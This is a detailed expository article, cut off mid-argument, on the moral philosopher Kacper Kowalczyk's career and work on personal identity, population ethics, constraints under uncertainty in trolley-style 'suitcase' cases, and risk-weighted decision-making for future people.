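# Kacper Kowalczyk: career and work on risk, harm and future people

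## Career, thesis and the ideas his work starts from

Kacper Kowalczyk is a moral philosopher who works on how to act when other people bear the risks of our choices, and on how to value lives that may never begin. He wrote his doctorate at the University of Oxford and has since published while at University College London. In *People in Suitcases* (2022), he asks whether moral prohibitions on harming people still hold when nobody knows who will be harmed. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), he and Nikhil Venkatesh reject an argument that risk-averse people should hasten human extinction.

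### Training, posts and funding

Kowalczyk did his doctorate at Oxford, though both papers carry a UCL address. The title page of his doctoral thesis, *Persons, Populations, and Value*, names St Anne's College and is dated 13 October 2020. Ralf Bader and Teru Thomas supervised the thesis. Wolfson College and the Faculty of Philosophy paid for the first part of his studies, and St Anne's and the Aristotelian Society paid for the rest. He had already explored the themes of the doctorate in "Metaphysics of Persons and Population Ethics", his thesis for the BPhil, a graduate degree in philosophy.

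*Transfinitely Transitive Value* (2021) is the first of Kowalczyk's papers to reflect his move to London, listing both St Anne's and UCL as his affiliations. The biographical note to *People in Suitcases* describes him as a Research Fellow at UCL. The 2024 paper still lists him at UCL but does not state his rank. It gives the London School of Economics as Venkatesh's affiliation, and Kowalczyk's thesis and papers do not record him studying or holding a post there.

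Venkatesh also studied at UCL. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists his 2023 dissertation there, *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, which defends utilitarianism. In their joint paper, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh thank the "other participants" of the UCL Global Priorities Reading Group, which suggests that they both attended it. They also report that Kowalczyk received money from Longview Philanthropy, which helps donors choose grants, while they were writing the paper. The money presumably came from a grant of £60,044 (about $74,557) that Open Philanthropy, a larger funder, recommended to Longview for his philosophy research. Open Philanthropy lists the grant under global catastrophic risks.

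None of this shows that Kowalczyk held a post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which ran from 2018 until the end of July 2025. The reading group was at UCL, and "global priorities research" is the name of a field. When the institute closed, it published a list of work by its staff, its affiliates and the outside contributors to its working papers, and Kowalczyk is not on it. His links to the institute are looser. Thomas, his supervisor, is listed as staff, as is Andreas Mogensen, whom Kowalczyk thanks for comments on his 2021 and 2022 papers. The institute also published the 2022 working paper by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh set out to answer. Pettigrew commented on their reply, and *The Monist* printed it directly after the finished version of his own paper.

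### A thesis against the importance of personal identity

Kowalczyk's thesis consists of six self-standing papers with one theme. He argues that it often doesn't matter whether the person who makes a sacrifice today or somebody else gets the benefit, though most people think it does.

He introduces the theme with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Doctors can save a premature baby, but doing so will lower her sibling's standard of living. In a variant of the case, the baby does not exist yet and would come into existence slightly later. Graphs of each child's wellbeing over time would differ between the two cases only by a tiny blip, for the baby's few days of life so far. Yet many people regard prolonging an existing life as quite different from creating a new one, and so treat the identity of the person who gets the good years as something that matters in itself.

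Chapter 1 is his main attack on that thought and develops arguments by Derek Parfit. In a hypothetical case called fission, one person divides into two, each of whom remembers the earlier life and carries on its plans. Whether the person on the left is the original seems to depend on whether there is also a person on the right. If so, identity is *extrinsic*, meaning that it depends on facts outside the individual concerned. Kowalczyk argues that almost every account of personal identity has this result, including some whose defenders say they avoid it, and that nothing of moral importance could be extrinsic in this way. He reaches the same conclusion about imaginary people who are psychologically like us but live for an enormously long time. He also argues that fission leaves identity indeterminate in a deeper way than vagueness does.

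He acknowledges that, at best, this shows that value cannot depend on how the stages of people's lives are grouped into persons. Someone could accept that and still care about the average welfare of those stages, or about equality between them.

In chapter 2 he discusses a rival argument from Mark Johnston. On one metaphysical view, a person is spread out through time, and the first forty years of a long life are intrinsically just like the whole life of someone who dies at forty. If moral status depends only on intrinsic features, those forty years seem to have a status of their own, which is a problem for ordinary morality because it counts persons. Kowalczyk has some sympathy with the challenge but thinks Johnston relies on a questionable account of what is intrinsic and on too simple a link between value and its metaphysical basis.

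Chapter 3 is about egalitarianism, which is well developed for fixed populations but much less so for cases where new people may come to exist. Kowalczyk identifies a form of it that egalitarians must accept if they think relations between people matter and also want to avoid the "levelling-down" objection, that egalitarianism implies there would be something good about blinding the sighted to reduce inequality. This form ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person before. He then argues that it has implausible implications when the choice includes creating people, and that it faces the levelling-down objection again.

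The ideas so far concern which outcomes are better. Even if identity did not matter to the value of outcomes, it might still matter to right and wrong. In another of Parfit's cases, an adult can impose a hardship on a child, either for that child's own later benefit or for an equal benefit to a younger brother. One could think the two results equally good and still think it forbidden to impose the hardship for the brother's benefit. This prohibition would be a *constraint*, a ban on doing or intending harm that holds even when the harm would prevent greater harm. Kowalczyk argues against constraints in Chapter 4, later published as *People in Suitcases*.

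### The value of an extra life

Chapter 5 became *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, which contains his most developed position in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The paper starts from transitivity, the rule that when one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, the first must also be at least as good as the third. Applying this rule repeatedly covers any finite chain. Kowalczyk extends it to infinite chains that approach a limit, as the numbers 1, ½, ¼ and so on approach 0. If each member of such a chain is at least as good as the next, then the first is at least as good as the limit. He adopts parallel principles for "better than", "worse than" and "equally good".

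Take a population A, and add a man named Zeno who has an 80-year life that is better the longer it goes on. Call the result A₁. In A₂ Zeno lives only 40 years, in A₃ only 20, and so on by halves. Nobody else's life changes, so each outcome is worse than the one before. The outcomes also get closer and closer to A, where Zeno never lives at all, because the region of space and time in which they differ from A shrinks towards nothing. So:

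A₁ ≻ A₂ ≻ A₃ ≻ … → A, and therefore A₁ ≻ A

Here "≻" means "is better than" and "→" means "approaches". Adding the good life is better than not adding it. By the same reasoning, adding a life that gets worse the longer it lasts is worse than not adding it, and adding a life that is neutral throughout makes no difference.

Kowalczyk is tempted to treat such a neutral life as having welfare zero, though not every step of his argument needs this. If we do treat it that way, we must reject some well-known theories. Average utilitarians rank outcomes by average welfare. If two people exist at −10 each, adding a third at −4 raises the average to −8, so on their view adding a miserable life is an improvement. Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up. If that amount is 5, then on their view adding a good life at level 3 makes the outcome worse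 by 2.

The argument also leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Start with 100 people at welfare 100. Add neutral lives, each of which leaves the value unchanged, until there are a million people and the average is 0.01. Then raise the total very slightly and share it equally. On a modest assumption about equality, this last step is an improvement, so a million people at just over 0.01 are better than the original hundred. Many philosophers would take this as a reason to reject a premise.

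For anyone who shares the common view of Broome's example, I think the premise most open to attack is that ever-shorter lives approach non-existence.

A critic could object that outcomes with different numbers of people are always at least some fixed distance apart. Kowalczyk replies that the physical similarity between such outcomes counts against this, and he offers a toy measure of distance to show that they can consistently be treated as arbitrarily close. He plots each life by its length and welfare, with non-existence at the origin. A life of 40 years with welfare 30 is then √(40² + 30²) = 50 units from non-existence, and the distance falls to zero as length and welfare do. A critic could still measure distance differently, and Kowalczyk grants that the appeal of his principles depends on the choice of measure. He also has to assume that time has no smallest unit, which he defends by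 pointing to standard physics.

A further result weakens the symmetry between good and bad lives. Many people think that there is a stronger reason not to create a miserable person than to create a happy one. Suppose that adding a miserable Zeno were better than leaving him out. Each halving of his lifespan would improve matters, yet the limit of the series, no Zeno, would be worse than its starting point. Every option would then be worse than some other. If we made the mirror-image mistake and supposed that adding a happy Zeno were worse than leaving him out, then leaving him out would not be worse than any other option. Kowalczyk concludes that a permission to add bad lives, unlike a permission not to add good ones, exposes people to a "money pump", a series of choices through which they pay for something they could have had for free.

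In Chapter 6 of the thesis, Kowalczyk uses the theory of rational choice to support the infinite principles. He argues that, for a suitable class of infinite sets of options, they guarantee an option worth choosing, keep choices consistent and protect against money pumps, as ordinary transitivity does for finite sets.

### Prospects, expected utility and ex-ante Pareto

In the Zeno cases, everyone knows the outcome of each choice. The 2022 and 2024 papers are mostly about choices with uncertain outcomes, and they use a few ideas from decision theory.

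A *prospect* is the set of possible outcomes an option has for a person or group, each with its probability. Suppose Ann's prospect if she has an operation is a 90% chance of living ten more years and a 10% chance of immediate death. If she refuses the operation, she will live exactly four more years, which is also a prospect, with a single outcome at 100%.

*Expected utility* turns a prospect into one number: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh write it as

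∑ p(x) u(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x and u(x) its value. If each year is worth 1 to Ann and death is worth 0, the operation scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, against 4 for refusing. But value need not rise in step with years. If she would value four years at 9.5 and ten years at only 10, the operation still scores 9 and she should refuse. Orthodox theory can therefore accommodate a good deal of caution, provided that the caution comes from how much Ann values the outcomes. It leaves no room for giving the bad outcome extra weight simply because it is the bad one, which is the feature of a rival theory that the 2024 paper examines.

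According to *ex-ante Pareto* ("ex ante" means "beforehand"), one should choose an option if it gives everyone affected a better prospect. Suppose that three people each face a 2/3 chance of death under one policy and a 1/3 chance under another, and that nothing else is at stake. Each has a better prospect under the second policy, so one should choose it, even if the person who then dies would have lived under the first. This comparison doesn't require a formula for expected utility, because a lower chance of death is better here on any sensible view of risk.

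Kowalczyk finds the principle attractive because a choice that violates it seems impossible to justify to the people it affects. He considers the objection that it would permit giving a committed Jehovah's Witness a risky but life-saving blood transfusion against the patient's convictions. He replies that loss of autonomy is itself a harm. If the loss is serious, the transfusion does not give the patient a better prospect, and if it is slight, the transfusion is right. The answer works, but the more things count towards a person's welfare, the harder it is to tell from survival chances alone whose prospect is better.

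Anna Mahtani has raised a different difficulty, about how we identify people. Each of the three has a 1/3 chance of death under the second policy when described by name, but one of them is certain to die when described as "whoever will die under the second policy". Kowalczyk expects a solution to come from logic, where similar puzzles are familiar, and adds that the principle avoids the problem if it is stated in terms of objective chances rather than anyone's state of knowledge.

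### Publications

- 2020: *Persons, Populations, and Value*, DPhil thesis, University of Oxford.
- 2021: "Transfinitely Transitive Value", *The Philosophical Quarterly*; PhilArchive gives volume 72, pages 108–134.
- 2022: "People in Suitcases", *Journal of Moral Philosophy*.
- 2024: "Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction", with Nikhil Venkatesh, *The Monist*, volume 107, pages 146–156.

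## Can it be right to harm someone when everyone's chances improve?

Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases* (online 2022, print 2023) begins with a case called Opaque Footbridge. A runaway trolley is heading for two people on a track, and a third person is on a footbridge above. All three, A, B and C, are inside suitcases that have just changed places at random, so nobody knows who is where. You can push a lever that topples the footbridge suitcase onto the track. This would kill the person inside but stop the trolley, saving the other two. If you do nothing, the two people on the track will die, so each person has a 2/3 chance of death. If you push the lever, only the person on the footbridge will die, so each person's chance of death falls to 1/3.

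Transparent Footbridge is the same, except that everyone knows who is in which suitcase. If A is on the footbridge, pushing will certainly kill A, who would otherwise certainly live. People who believe in constraints usually think you must not push.

### Five views of the two cases

Kowalczyk compares three main views. *Permissivism* has no constraints, so you should push in both cases. It includes consequentialism, on which only the value of outcomes makes acts right or wrong, but permissivist views can also permit doing less than the best. *Ex-ante deontology* keeps constraints except where breaking them gives everyone affected a better prospect, so you should push only when the suitcases are opaque. *Ex-post deontology* keeps constraints even where breaking them would improve everyone's prospects, so you should push in neither case.

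He also considers two compromises. Caspar Hare holds that you must push in the opaque case. But he thinks that once you know the individuals and the details of their lives, your reasons for and against pushing become incommensurable, meaning that neither set is stronger and they are not equal, so you may do either. In *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, Setiya (2020) also argues that ignorance of who will die matters to the ethics of killing, but he finds the incommensurability in the opaque case, between people's interest in survival and their autonomy.

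| View | Opaque Footbridge | Transparent Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | Push | Push |
| Ex-ante deontology | Push | Don't push |
| Ex-post deontology | Don't push | Don't push |
| Hare | Push | Either |
| Setiya | Either | Don't push |

Ex-ante deontology has an obvious appeal. Robert Nozick, a prominent defender of constraints, justified them by pointing out that the victim gets no compensating good from the sacrifice. But in Opaque Footbridge everyone gets a better chance of living, at least given what anyone knows at the time.

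This assumes that dying as a train stop is not much worse for the victim than dying under the trolley. Judith Thomson thought that some ways of being killed for others' benefit are worse than a natural death. But if we go by expected utility and count survival as zero, dying as a train stop would have to be more than twice as bad to outweigh the benefit of halving the risk.

### Stopping halfway

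Ex-ante deontology runs into trouble when there is more than one decision to make. In Case One, it is 12:00 and nobody knows who is where, but everyone will peek out by 13:00. The trolley arrives at 13:15. The lever is rusty, so you can topple the suitcase only if you start pushing at 12:00 and keep going. If you stop at 13:00, the person on the footbridge will see you and be mildly traumatised by realising how close they came to death. You can also walk away at 12:00.

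An ex-ante deontologist starts pushing, because that gives everyone a better prospect. At 13:00 the deontologist learns that the person on the footbridge is, say, A. Continuing is now bad for A, so the constraint applies again and the deontologist stops. The two people on the track still die and A has suffered for nothing, an outcome that was predictable at noon.

Kowalczyk says that this violates *Sequential Pareto*, the principle that one may not follow a course of action that is certain to have the same outcome as another available one, except that someone is worse off. A deontologist would find this principle hard to reject here, because the better alternative is to walk away, which kills nobody.

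The two compromise views have a similar problem. Hare's view requires you to start and permits you to stop, while Setiya's permits you to start and requires you to stop. Neither requires you to cause the trauma, but both permit it, and Kowalczyk thinks that is bad enough. He also doubts their explanations, arguing that knowing the details of people's lives can't be what matters, since the transparent case would seem no different if the three people were perfect duplicates. He rejects autonomy as an explanation because the opaque case would seem no different if they were small children.

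### Looking ahead

One way to repair the view is *sophisticated choice*, which means choosing now based on what one predicts one will choose later. In Case One, a sophisticated ex-ante deontologist knows at 12:00 that if she starts, she will later stop. Starting therefore gives everyone a 2/3 chance of death and a 1/3 chance of mild trauma. Walking away gives everyone the same chance of death but no trauma, so she walks away.

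Case Two brings the problem back. The lever now works instantly, and you can't leave before 13:00. You can push at 12:00, or wait until everyone has peeked out and decide then. If you push at 12:00, the two survivors will be mildly traumatised by an extra hour of screaming from the person who fell. If you push at 13:00, they won't. The sophisticated deontologist predicts a refusal to push at 13:00, when the victim will have a name. So the choice at noon looks like this:

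- Wait: each person dies with probability 2/3 and otherwise lives unharmed.
- Push now: each person dies with probability 1/3 and otherwise lives with mild trauma.

If the trauma is mild enough, pushing now gives everyone a better prospect. But waiting and then pushing would have led to the same death without any trauma. The deontologist has in effect made two people suffer to avoid learning who is on the footbridge.

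A defender of constraints has a better reply here than in Case One. The superior plan includes pushing at 13:00, which the defender regards as a wrongful killing, and it is not obvious that you should be faulted for not following a plan you could complete only by doing wrong. Kowalczyk replies that the plan is available because no external obstacle blocks it. This shows that you could carry it out, but the defender may still deny that your conduct should be judged against it.

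The objection about avoiding information doesn't depend on that dispute, and his thesis contains a more extreme example. Suppose you already know who is where, but A, B and C don't and never will. You can take a pill that makes you forget. If you take it, you will push, and if you don't, you won't. So all three, if they care only about themselves, will beg you to take it, and Kowalczyk argues that sophisticated ex-ante deontology implies that you should.

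### Sticking to the plan

*Resolute choice* means choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it later. At 12:00 in Case Two, the plan with the best prospect for everyone is to wait and push at 13:00. A resolute ex-ante deontologist follows this plan even after seeing the victim's face. Nobody suffers needless trauma, and there is no reason to avoid information. Thomson once defended a view of this kind, on which killing one person to save others is permissible if it was earlier to the advantage of everyone in the group and all that has changed is that we now know who will die.

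Kowalczyk has three objections to this view. First, it makes the distant past matter in a way that is hard to believe. If in 1990 you foresaw a Transparent Footbridge case involving A, B and C in 2020, whether you may push in 2020 would depend on whether you also foresaw who would be on the footbridge. Second, it is unclear how far back one has to look. Third, the view undermines the intuitions that attract people to deontology. If you saw someone about to throw a bystander under a trolley, you couldn't be sure this was wrong, because there might have been an earlier time when the act was in everyone's interest.

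The past often matters to what we may do, as with promises and consent. But the resolute view that he attacks requires only that the plan was once in everyone's interest, even if nobody agreed to it or adopted it. A deontologist could require actual agreement instead, which would make the 1990 example a much weaker objection, but that view would no longer justify pushing in Opaque Footbridge, where nobody has agreed to anything.

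### From shuffled suitcases to a veil of ignorance

The economist John Harsanyi argued that we should judge how to distribute benefits and burdens as if we were behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which person we will be. Brian Barry objected that even if I would choose something in ignorance, that gives me no reason to choose it now that I know who I am. The published paper answers this objection only in a footnote, but Kowalczyk sets out the full argument in his thesis.

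Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two people can gain at the other's expense. After seeing how it lands, you may intervene, which gives the winner a benefit of 10 and imposes a loss of 4 on the loser. You could plan to intervene always, never, only on heads or only on tails. Kowalczyk uses a principle of symmetry to rule out the last two plans because they favour one person over the other. Planning always to intervene gives each person an expected gain of ½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3, compared with 0 for never intervening. If that makes it the better prospect for both people, it is the plan to choose under the ex-ante Pareto principle.

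Two further steps apply the argument to cases where you know who will lose. First, if it was right to plan to impose the loss, it is still right to impose it once the coin has landed, provided that you have made no mistake in between. Second, if it is right to impose the loss after a period of ignorance, it is equally right when you knew all along who would lose. So you should impose a loss of 4 on one person to give another a benefit of 10, even when no coin is involved. Using a many-sided die extends the result to larger groups.

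This answers Barry well, because the ignorance is real and principles about choice over time link decisions made in ignorance to decisions made with full knowledge. The argument also covers compromise views that the suitcase cases might have missed. But an ex-post deontologist can reject it at its first use of ex-ante Pareto.

### Refusing to push at all

A defender of constraints could limit that principle to cases that involve no doing or intending of harm, and in later work with Aidan Penn, Kowalczyk acknowledges that it can be read this way. The principle would then not apply to Opaque Footbridge. Kowalczyk therefore begins his argument against ex-post deontology with a weaker principle, that when exactly one person is affected, one should choose the option with the best prospect for that person.

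Two Opaque Tracks, a case adapted from Hare, replaces the lever with a separate choice for each person. A second track runs beside the first, with its own trolley, footbridge and three suitcases full of sand. Button *a* moves A to the corresponding position on the second track, and buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C. Moving anyone also topples the suitcase on the second footbridge, which stops the second trolley. So pressing *a* reduces A's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and does not change B's or C's. Pressing all three buttons has the same result as pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge.

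Hare argues that you should press each button whatever you do later, and therefore that you should press all three. Kowalczyk agrees with the conclusion but not the argument. If pressing *a* will lead you to press *b* and *c*, and not pressing it will lead you to press nothing, then your choice about *a* amounts to the choice in Opaque Footbridge. An ex-post deontologist may reasonably hold that whether one act is permissible depends on later acts.

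His own argument includes those later acts. In the Timer Case, a timer controls who moves to the second track, and you have four chances to stop it.

| You stop the timer at | Who moves | Chance of death for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody, and the survivor is mildly traumatised | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| 12:30 | A, B and C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 13:00 | A and B | 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 13:30 | A | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
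| Never | Nobody | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |

The argument starts with the last choice, at 13:30, when stopping helps A and affects nobody else, so you should stop. At 13:00 you know this, so you are choosing between moving A alone and moving both A and B. Only B's prospects are at stake, so you should stop for B's sake. By the same reasoning, you should stop at 12:30 for C's sake. At 12:00, waiting therefore means that all three will move, which is equivalent to pushing in Opaque Footbridge. Ex-post deontology forbids that, so you must stop the timer immediately. Two people then die and the survivor is traumatised. If you had never stopped the timer, two people would still have died, but the survivor would not have been traumatised.

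The argument assumes that you expect to act permissibly in the future if you have done so up to now. Kowalczyk takes this for granted, saying he lacks the space to discuss it. The assumption seems modest, since it doesn't apply to people who have already acted wrongly.

The one-person principle is easier to dispute. When only A has moved, A's fall would stop a trolley that was heading for sand. Once B has moved too, there is a 1/3 chance that A will die as the means of saving B. Moving B doesn't raise A's overall chance of death, but someone who thinks that using people wrongs them even when it doesn't harm their interests could deny that moving B affects only B.

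Kowalczyk calls this "causal fetishism", caring more about the causal structure of a situation than about the people in it. You could refuse to kill A in Transparent Footbridge because you care about A, but that can't be your reason for refusing B the move, since B would want it and A's survival chances are the same.

The charge is forceful but not decisive. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on the blog Hands and Cities, points out that some philosophers think people simply have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be protected from harm, and that this has no deeper explanation. The essay then criticises such justifications. A deontologist who accepts such a justification isn't inconsistent, but will find it harder to say that constraints exist for the sake of the people they protect.

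### A cycle without any uncertainty

A deontologist might fall back on the more limited claim that we should break a constraint only when the actual outcome, and not just the prospect, is best for everyone affected. Kowalczyk calls this minimally Paretian deontology. It doesn't apply to Opaque Footbridge, where somebody is bound to lose, so it avoids the earlier objections.

His reply is the Shuffle Case, in which everyone can see who is where, but the three people keep changing places. A is on the footbridge first, then B, then C, then briefly A again. You can leave on the hour, which stops the shuffle, or on the half hour you can push whoever is then on the footbridge.

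| Option | Who dies | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Wait to the end | B and C | A |
| (b) Push C at 12:30 | C | A and B |
| (c) Leave at 12:00 | A and B | C |
| (d) Push B at 11:30 | B | A and C |
| (e) Leave at 11:00 | A and C | B |
| (f) Push A at 10:30 | A | B and C |
| (g) Leave at 10:00 | B and C | A, mildly traumatised |

Now compare them in pairs:

1. (b) beats (a). A lives and C dies either way, but (b) also saves B.
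2. (c) beats (b), because (b) kills C to save the others and is worse for C.
3. (d) beats (c). B dies and C lives either way, but (d) also saves A.
4. (e) beats (d), because (d) kills B to save the others.
5. (f) beats (e). A dies and B lives either way, but (f) also saves C.
6. (g) beats (f), because (f) kills A to save the others.
7. (a) beats (g). The same two people die, but A avoids the trauma.

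The comparisons form a cycle, so every option is worse than some other. If the deontologist reasons backwards, as in the Timer Case, they have to leave at 10:00 and traumatise A, even though waiting until the end would have been better for A and no worse for anyone else.

The argument is weakest where Kowalczyk counts leaving as withdrawing aid, and so as allowing harm rather than doing it. If you leave at 12:00, A is stuck on the track, but if you had stayed and done nothing, A would have ended up safe. A deontologist who thinks that leaving harms A could therefore reject the second comparison, which would break the cycle.

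### How firm the conclusion is

Kowalczyk concludes that we should accept permissivism, and that deontology, not consequentialism, fails to take individual people seriously. He says that he will "argue" that we must choose between commonsense deontology and a more consequentialist morality, but only "suggest" that we choose the latter. He argues by eliminating alternatives and gives no independent reason to think that only outcomes matter. Someone who finds causal fetishism less objectionable than killing A in plain view can still choose ex-post deontology.

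Permissivism may have problems of its own. In 2024 Kowalczyk and Penn turned to *moral options*, permissions to do less than the best, which permissivists can accept. Suppose that you and a stranger are on two islands. A ship is carrying one dose of medicine, which would save either your leg or the stranger's life. It is heading for the nearer island, but because of fog you can't tell which of you is there. You can redirect it to the farther island, but this would cause a delay and more suffering for whoever gets the dose.

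If you knew where you were, it seems you would be allowed to redirect the ship in either case, whether to save your own leg or to make a sacrifice for the stranger. But in the fog, redirecting it gives each of you the same 50% chance of rescue, only later, which is a worse prospect for both of you. Judging options by people's prospects avoids allowing this, but the difficulty returns if the fog clears before you choose. Redirecting would then be permissible whatever you learned, so you could follow a plan that was worse for both of you from the start.

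Kowalczyk and Penn conclude that a morality justifiable to each individual may have to be more demanding than common-sense morality. They see this as a drawback for those who want morality to be justifiable in this way, but they don't argue that it must be.

### The 2026 discussion

In May 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog brought the paper to a wider audience with *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*. He is much more confident than Kowalczyk and thinks deontologists have no plausible reply. Most of the essay retells the paper, but he adds several arguments of his own and others from the literature.

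One question is what counts as knowing who someone is. Hare had imagined seeing an ear through a crack in the suitcase. If pushing becomes wrong once you know who is inside, it is unclear how much you have to see. The blogger adds a case with six identical twins, and another in which you run at the person on the footbridge with your eyes closed. It would be odd if closing your eyes made the killing permissible.

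Kowalczyk offers a medical case against ex-post deontology. Nine of ten unconscious patients have a fatal disease, and nobody knows which nine. A drug given to all ten will cure the nine and kill the tenth. He says the doctor should surely give it, and asks why it would then be wrong to push the lever. But many deontologists distinguish harm that is a side effect of a rescue from harm that is the means to it. The tenth patient's death does nothing to save the others, while the falling suitcase stops the trolley. The example therefore counts against a ban on all lethal harm, but a deontologist who objects only to using people as a means can accept it.

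One reader replied that the essay only restates the definition of deontology, a view on which you sometimes shouldn't do what is best for people in expectation. This is a fair reply to Opaque Footbridge alone, but not to Case One or the Timer Case, where someone is certain to suffer and nobody gains.

Others said that real people never face such precisely specified choices, or that rules against harm are valuable because they build trust and protect us from our own bad reasoning. The blogger answered that the second position is a form of consequentialism that he accepts. Kowalczyk does mention a real proposal for a lottery of this kind, for Allied bomber crews in the Second World War, though the precise timings in his cases are artificial.

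A more searching reply was that pushing doesn't improve everyone's chances, because it is worse for whoever is on the footbridge. This is Mahtani's puzzle again. The reply is harder to defend in Kowalczyk's variant of Case Two, where you can commit to pushing before an indeterministic device shuffles the suitcases. At that point there is no fact about who will be on the footbridge, so the commitment doesn't worsen anyone's chances. The same reader also held that you may not sacrifice anyone but yourself without their consent. That principle would rule out the commitment too, even though A, B and C would each want you to make it.

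## Whose attitude to risk should count when others bear the risk?

Pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge cuts everyone's chance of death, so cautious and daring people alike would want you to do it. With many gambles, though, people would disagree even if they agreed about the odds and about how good each outcome would be. In their 2024 paper, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh ask whether someone who chooses for others should follow those people's attitudes to risk. They criticise this argument:

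1. More than one risk attitude is permissible, so someone whose action affects other people should consult all of their risk attitudes and let the more risk-averse ones count for more.
2. So when we affect large numbers of future people who might be risk-averse, we should be significantly risk-averse ourselves.
3. So in these cases we should support strong precautions.

The philosopher Lara Buchak uses a version of the argument to support costly action on climate change, and Richard Pettigrew extends it to hastening human extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject all three steps, but their objections to the first two don't depend on anyone's view of extinction.

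### Extra weight for bad outcomes

The argument relies on *risk-weighted expected-utility theory*, which Buchak developed from earlier work by John Quiggin. In ordinary expected utility, an outcome's weight is its probability. Buchak lets the weight depend also on how the outcome ranks among the others. A rational person maximises

∑ [r(p(≥x)) − r(p(>x))] u(x)

Here u(x) is the value of outcome x, p(≥x) is the probability of getting something at least as good as x, and p(>x) is the probability of getting something better. The *risk function* r rises continuously from 0 to 1, and its shape represents a person's risk attitude.

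If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², worse outcomes count for more and the person is risk-averse. On a fair coin toss, the better result gets a weight of (½)² = 0.25 and the worse result gets the other 0.75. If r(x) = √x, the person is risk-seeking, and the weights for the same toss are about 0.71 for the better result and 0.29 for the worse.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives the example of choosing between law school and music school. Music offers a 10% chance of success, which is worth 10, and law offers a 99% chance of success, which is worth 1. Failure in either is worth 0.

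| Risk function | Law school | Music school |
|---|---|---|
| r(x) = x (neutral) | 0.99 | 1 |
| r(x) = x² (risk-averse) | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| r(x) = √x (risk-seeking) | 0.99 | 3.16 |

For the risk-averse person, law would stay ahead even if success in music were worth 90.

Buchak thinks a wide range of these attitudes is reasonable. Anyone pursuing a goal under uncertainty has to balance prudence (making sure the worse outcomes aren't too bad or too likely) against venturesomeness (making sure the better ones are very good). She sees no argument for one correct balance, though choosing law despite a 98% chance of success in music would be unreasonably cautious. The balance matters most in one-off choices with high stakes, because a long series of small gambles is almost certain to have a result close to its average.

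### Deferring to other people

If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, it is unclear which one to use on somebody else's behalf. Johanna Thoma's survey *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) compares two medical treatments. One is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and the other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The second has a smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but a cautious patient could reasonably prefer the first. Someone choosing for the patient might be free to use any reasonable attitude, or might have to use the same attitude for every patient or defer to the patient. Buchak finds it intuitive that we must defer, while Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more conservative for other people than they would be for themselves. Thoma concludes that appeals to intuition will do little to settle the question.

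Under Buchak's *Risk Principle*, when you choose for someone else, you use their risk attitude if you know it and otherwise assume the most risk-averse reasonable attitude. She estimates that this attitude gives the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, whereas the risk function r(x) = x² gives it three times as much. Since we don't know future people's risk attitudes, she holds that we should be very cautious in decisions that mainly affect them.

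She defends this default by contrasting risk with taste. The popularity of chocolate ice cream can be enough reason to buy it for an acquaintance, even if a sizeable minority prefer vanilla. But she doesn't think most people's willingness to accept a risk justifies imposing it on someone who may be in a sizeable minority who wouldn't.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, keeps the tilt towards caution but weakens it. He objects that, under Buchak's principle, a one-in-a-million chance that your acquaintance would refuse the risk is enough to rule it out. He would have you weigh the possible attitudes by how likely they are, and then give the cautious ones somewhat more weight than the evidence alone supports. For a group, he suggests a weighted average of the members' risk functions:

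R = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + … + λₙRₙ

The weights λ add up to 1 and are larger for more risk-averse people. Suppose one person has r(x) = x² and λ = 2/3, and another has r(x) = √x and λ = 1/3. Their combined function gives the better outcome of a coin toss a weight of 0.40, so the pair count as mildly cautious about the toss.

### Ann and Bob

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh begin with a dilemma about whether a person's risk attitude expresses what is in their best interest. If it is only a personal judgement about how to pursue one's goals, which is close to Buchak's description, they see little reason for others to follow it when making decisions that affect the person's interests, except perhaps for a legal proxy or an elected representative.

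The argument for this half of the dilemma is incomplete, because we can have reasons to respect someone's judgement that don't come from their interests. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, compares overriding a risk attitude with paternalism. If I choose for your sake but use my own attitude, I substitute my judgement for yours on a matter that concerns your welfare. If I accept that your attitude is as reasonable as mine, I can't even claim to know better. The comparison is strongest when the choice would normally have been yours, and weaker when, for example, a minister chooses flood defences for a city.

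Now suppose that risk attitudes do express people's interests, and that a choice between two policies affects only Ann and Bob. Let a small benefit be worth 1 and a large one 10.

| Probability | First policy: Ann | First policy: Bob | Second policy: Ann | Second policy: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 98% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both have r(x) = x². The first policy gives Ann a certain 1. The second is worth less to her:

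(0.99² − 0.01²) × 1 + 0.01² × 10 = 0.98 + 0.001 = 0.981

For Bob, the first policy is worth 0.01² × 10 = 0.001 and the second is worth 0.02² × 1 = 0.0004. So both people prefer the first policy, and if what they prefer is best for them, the first policy is better for everyone affected.

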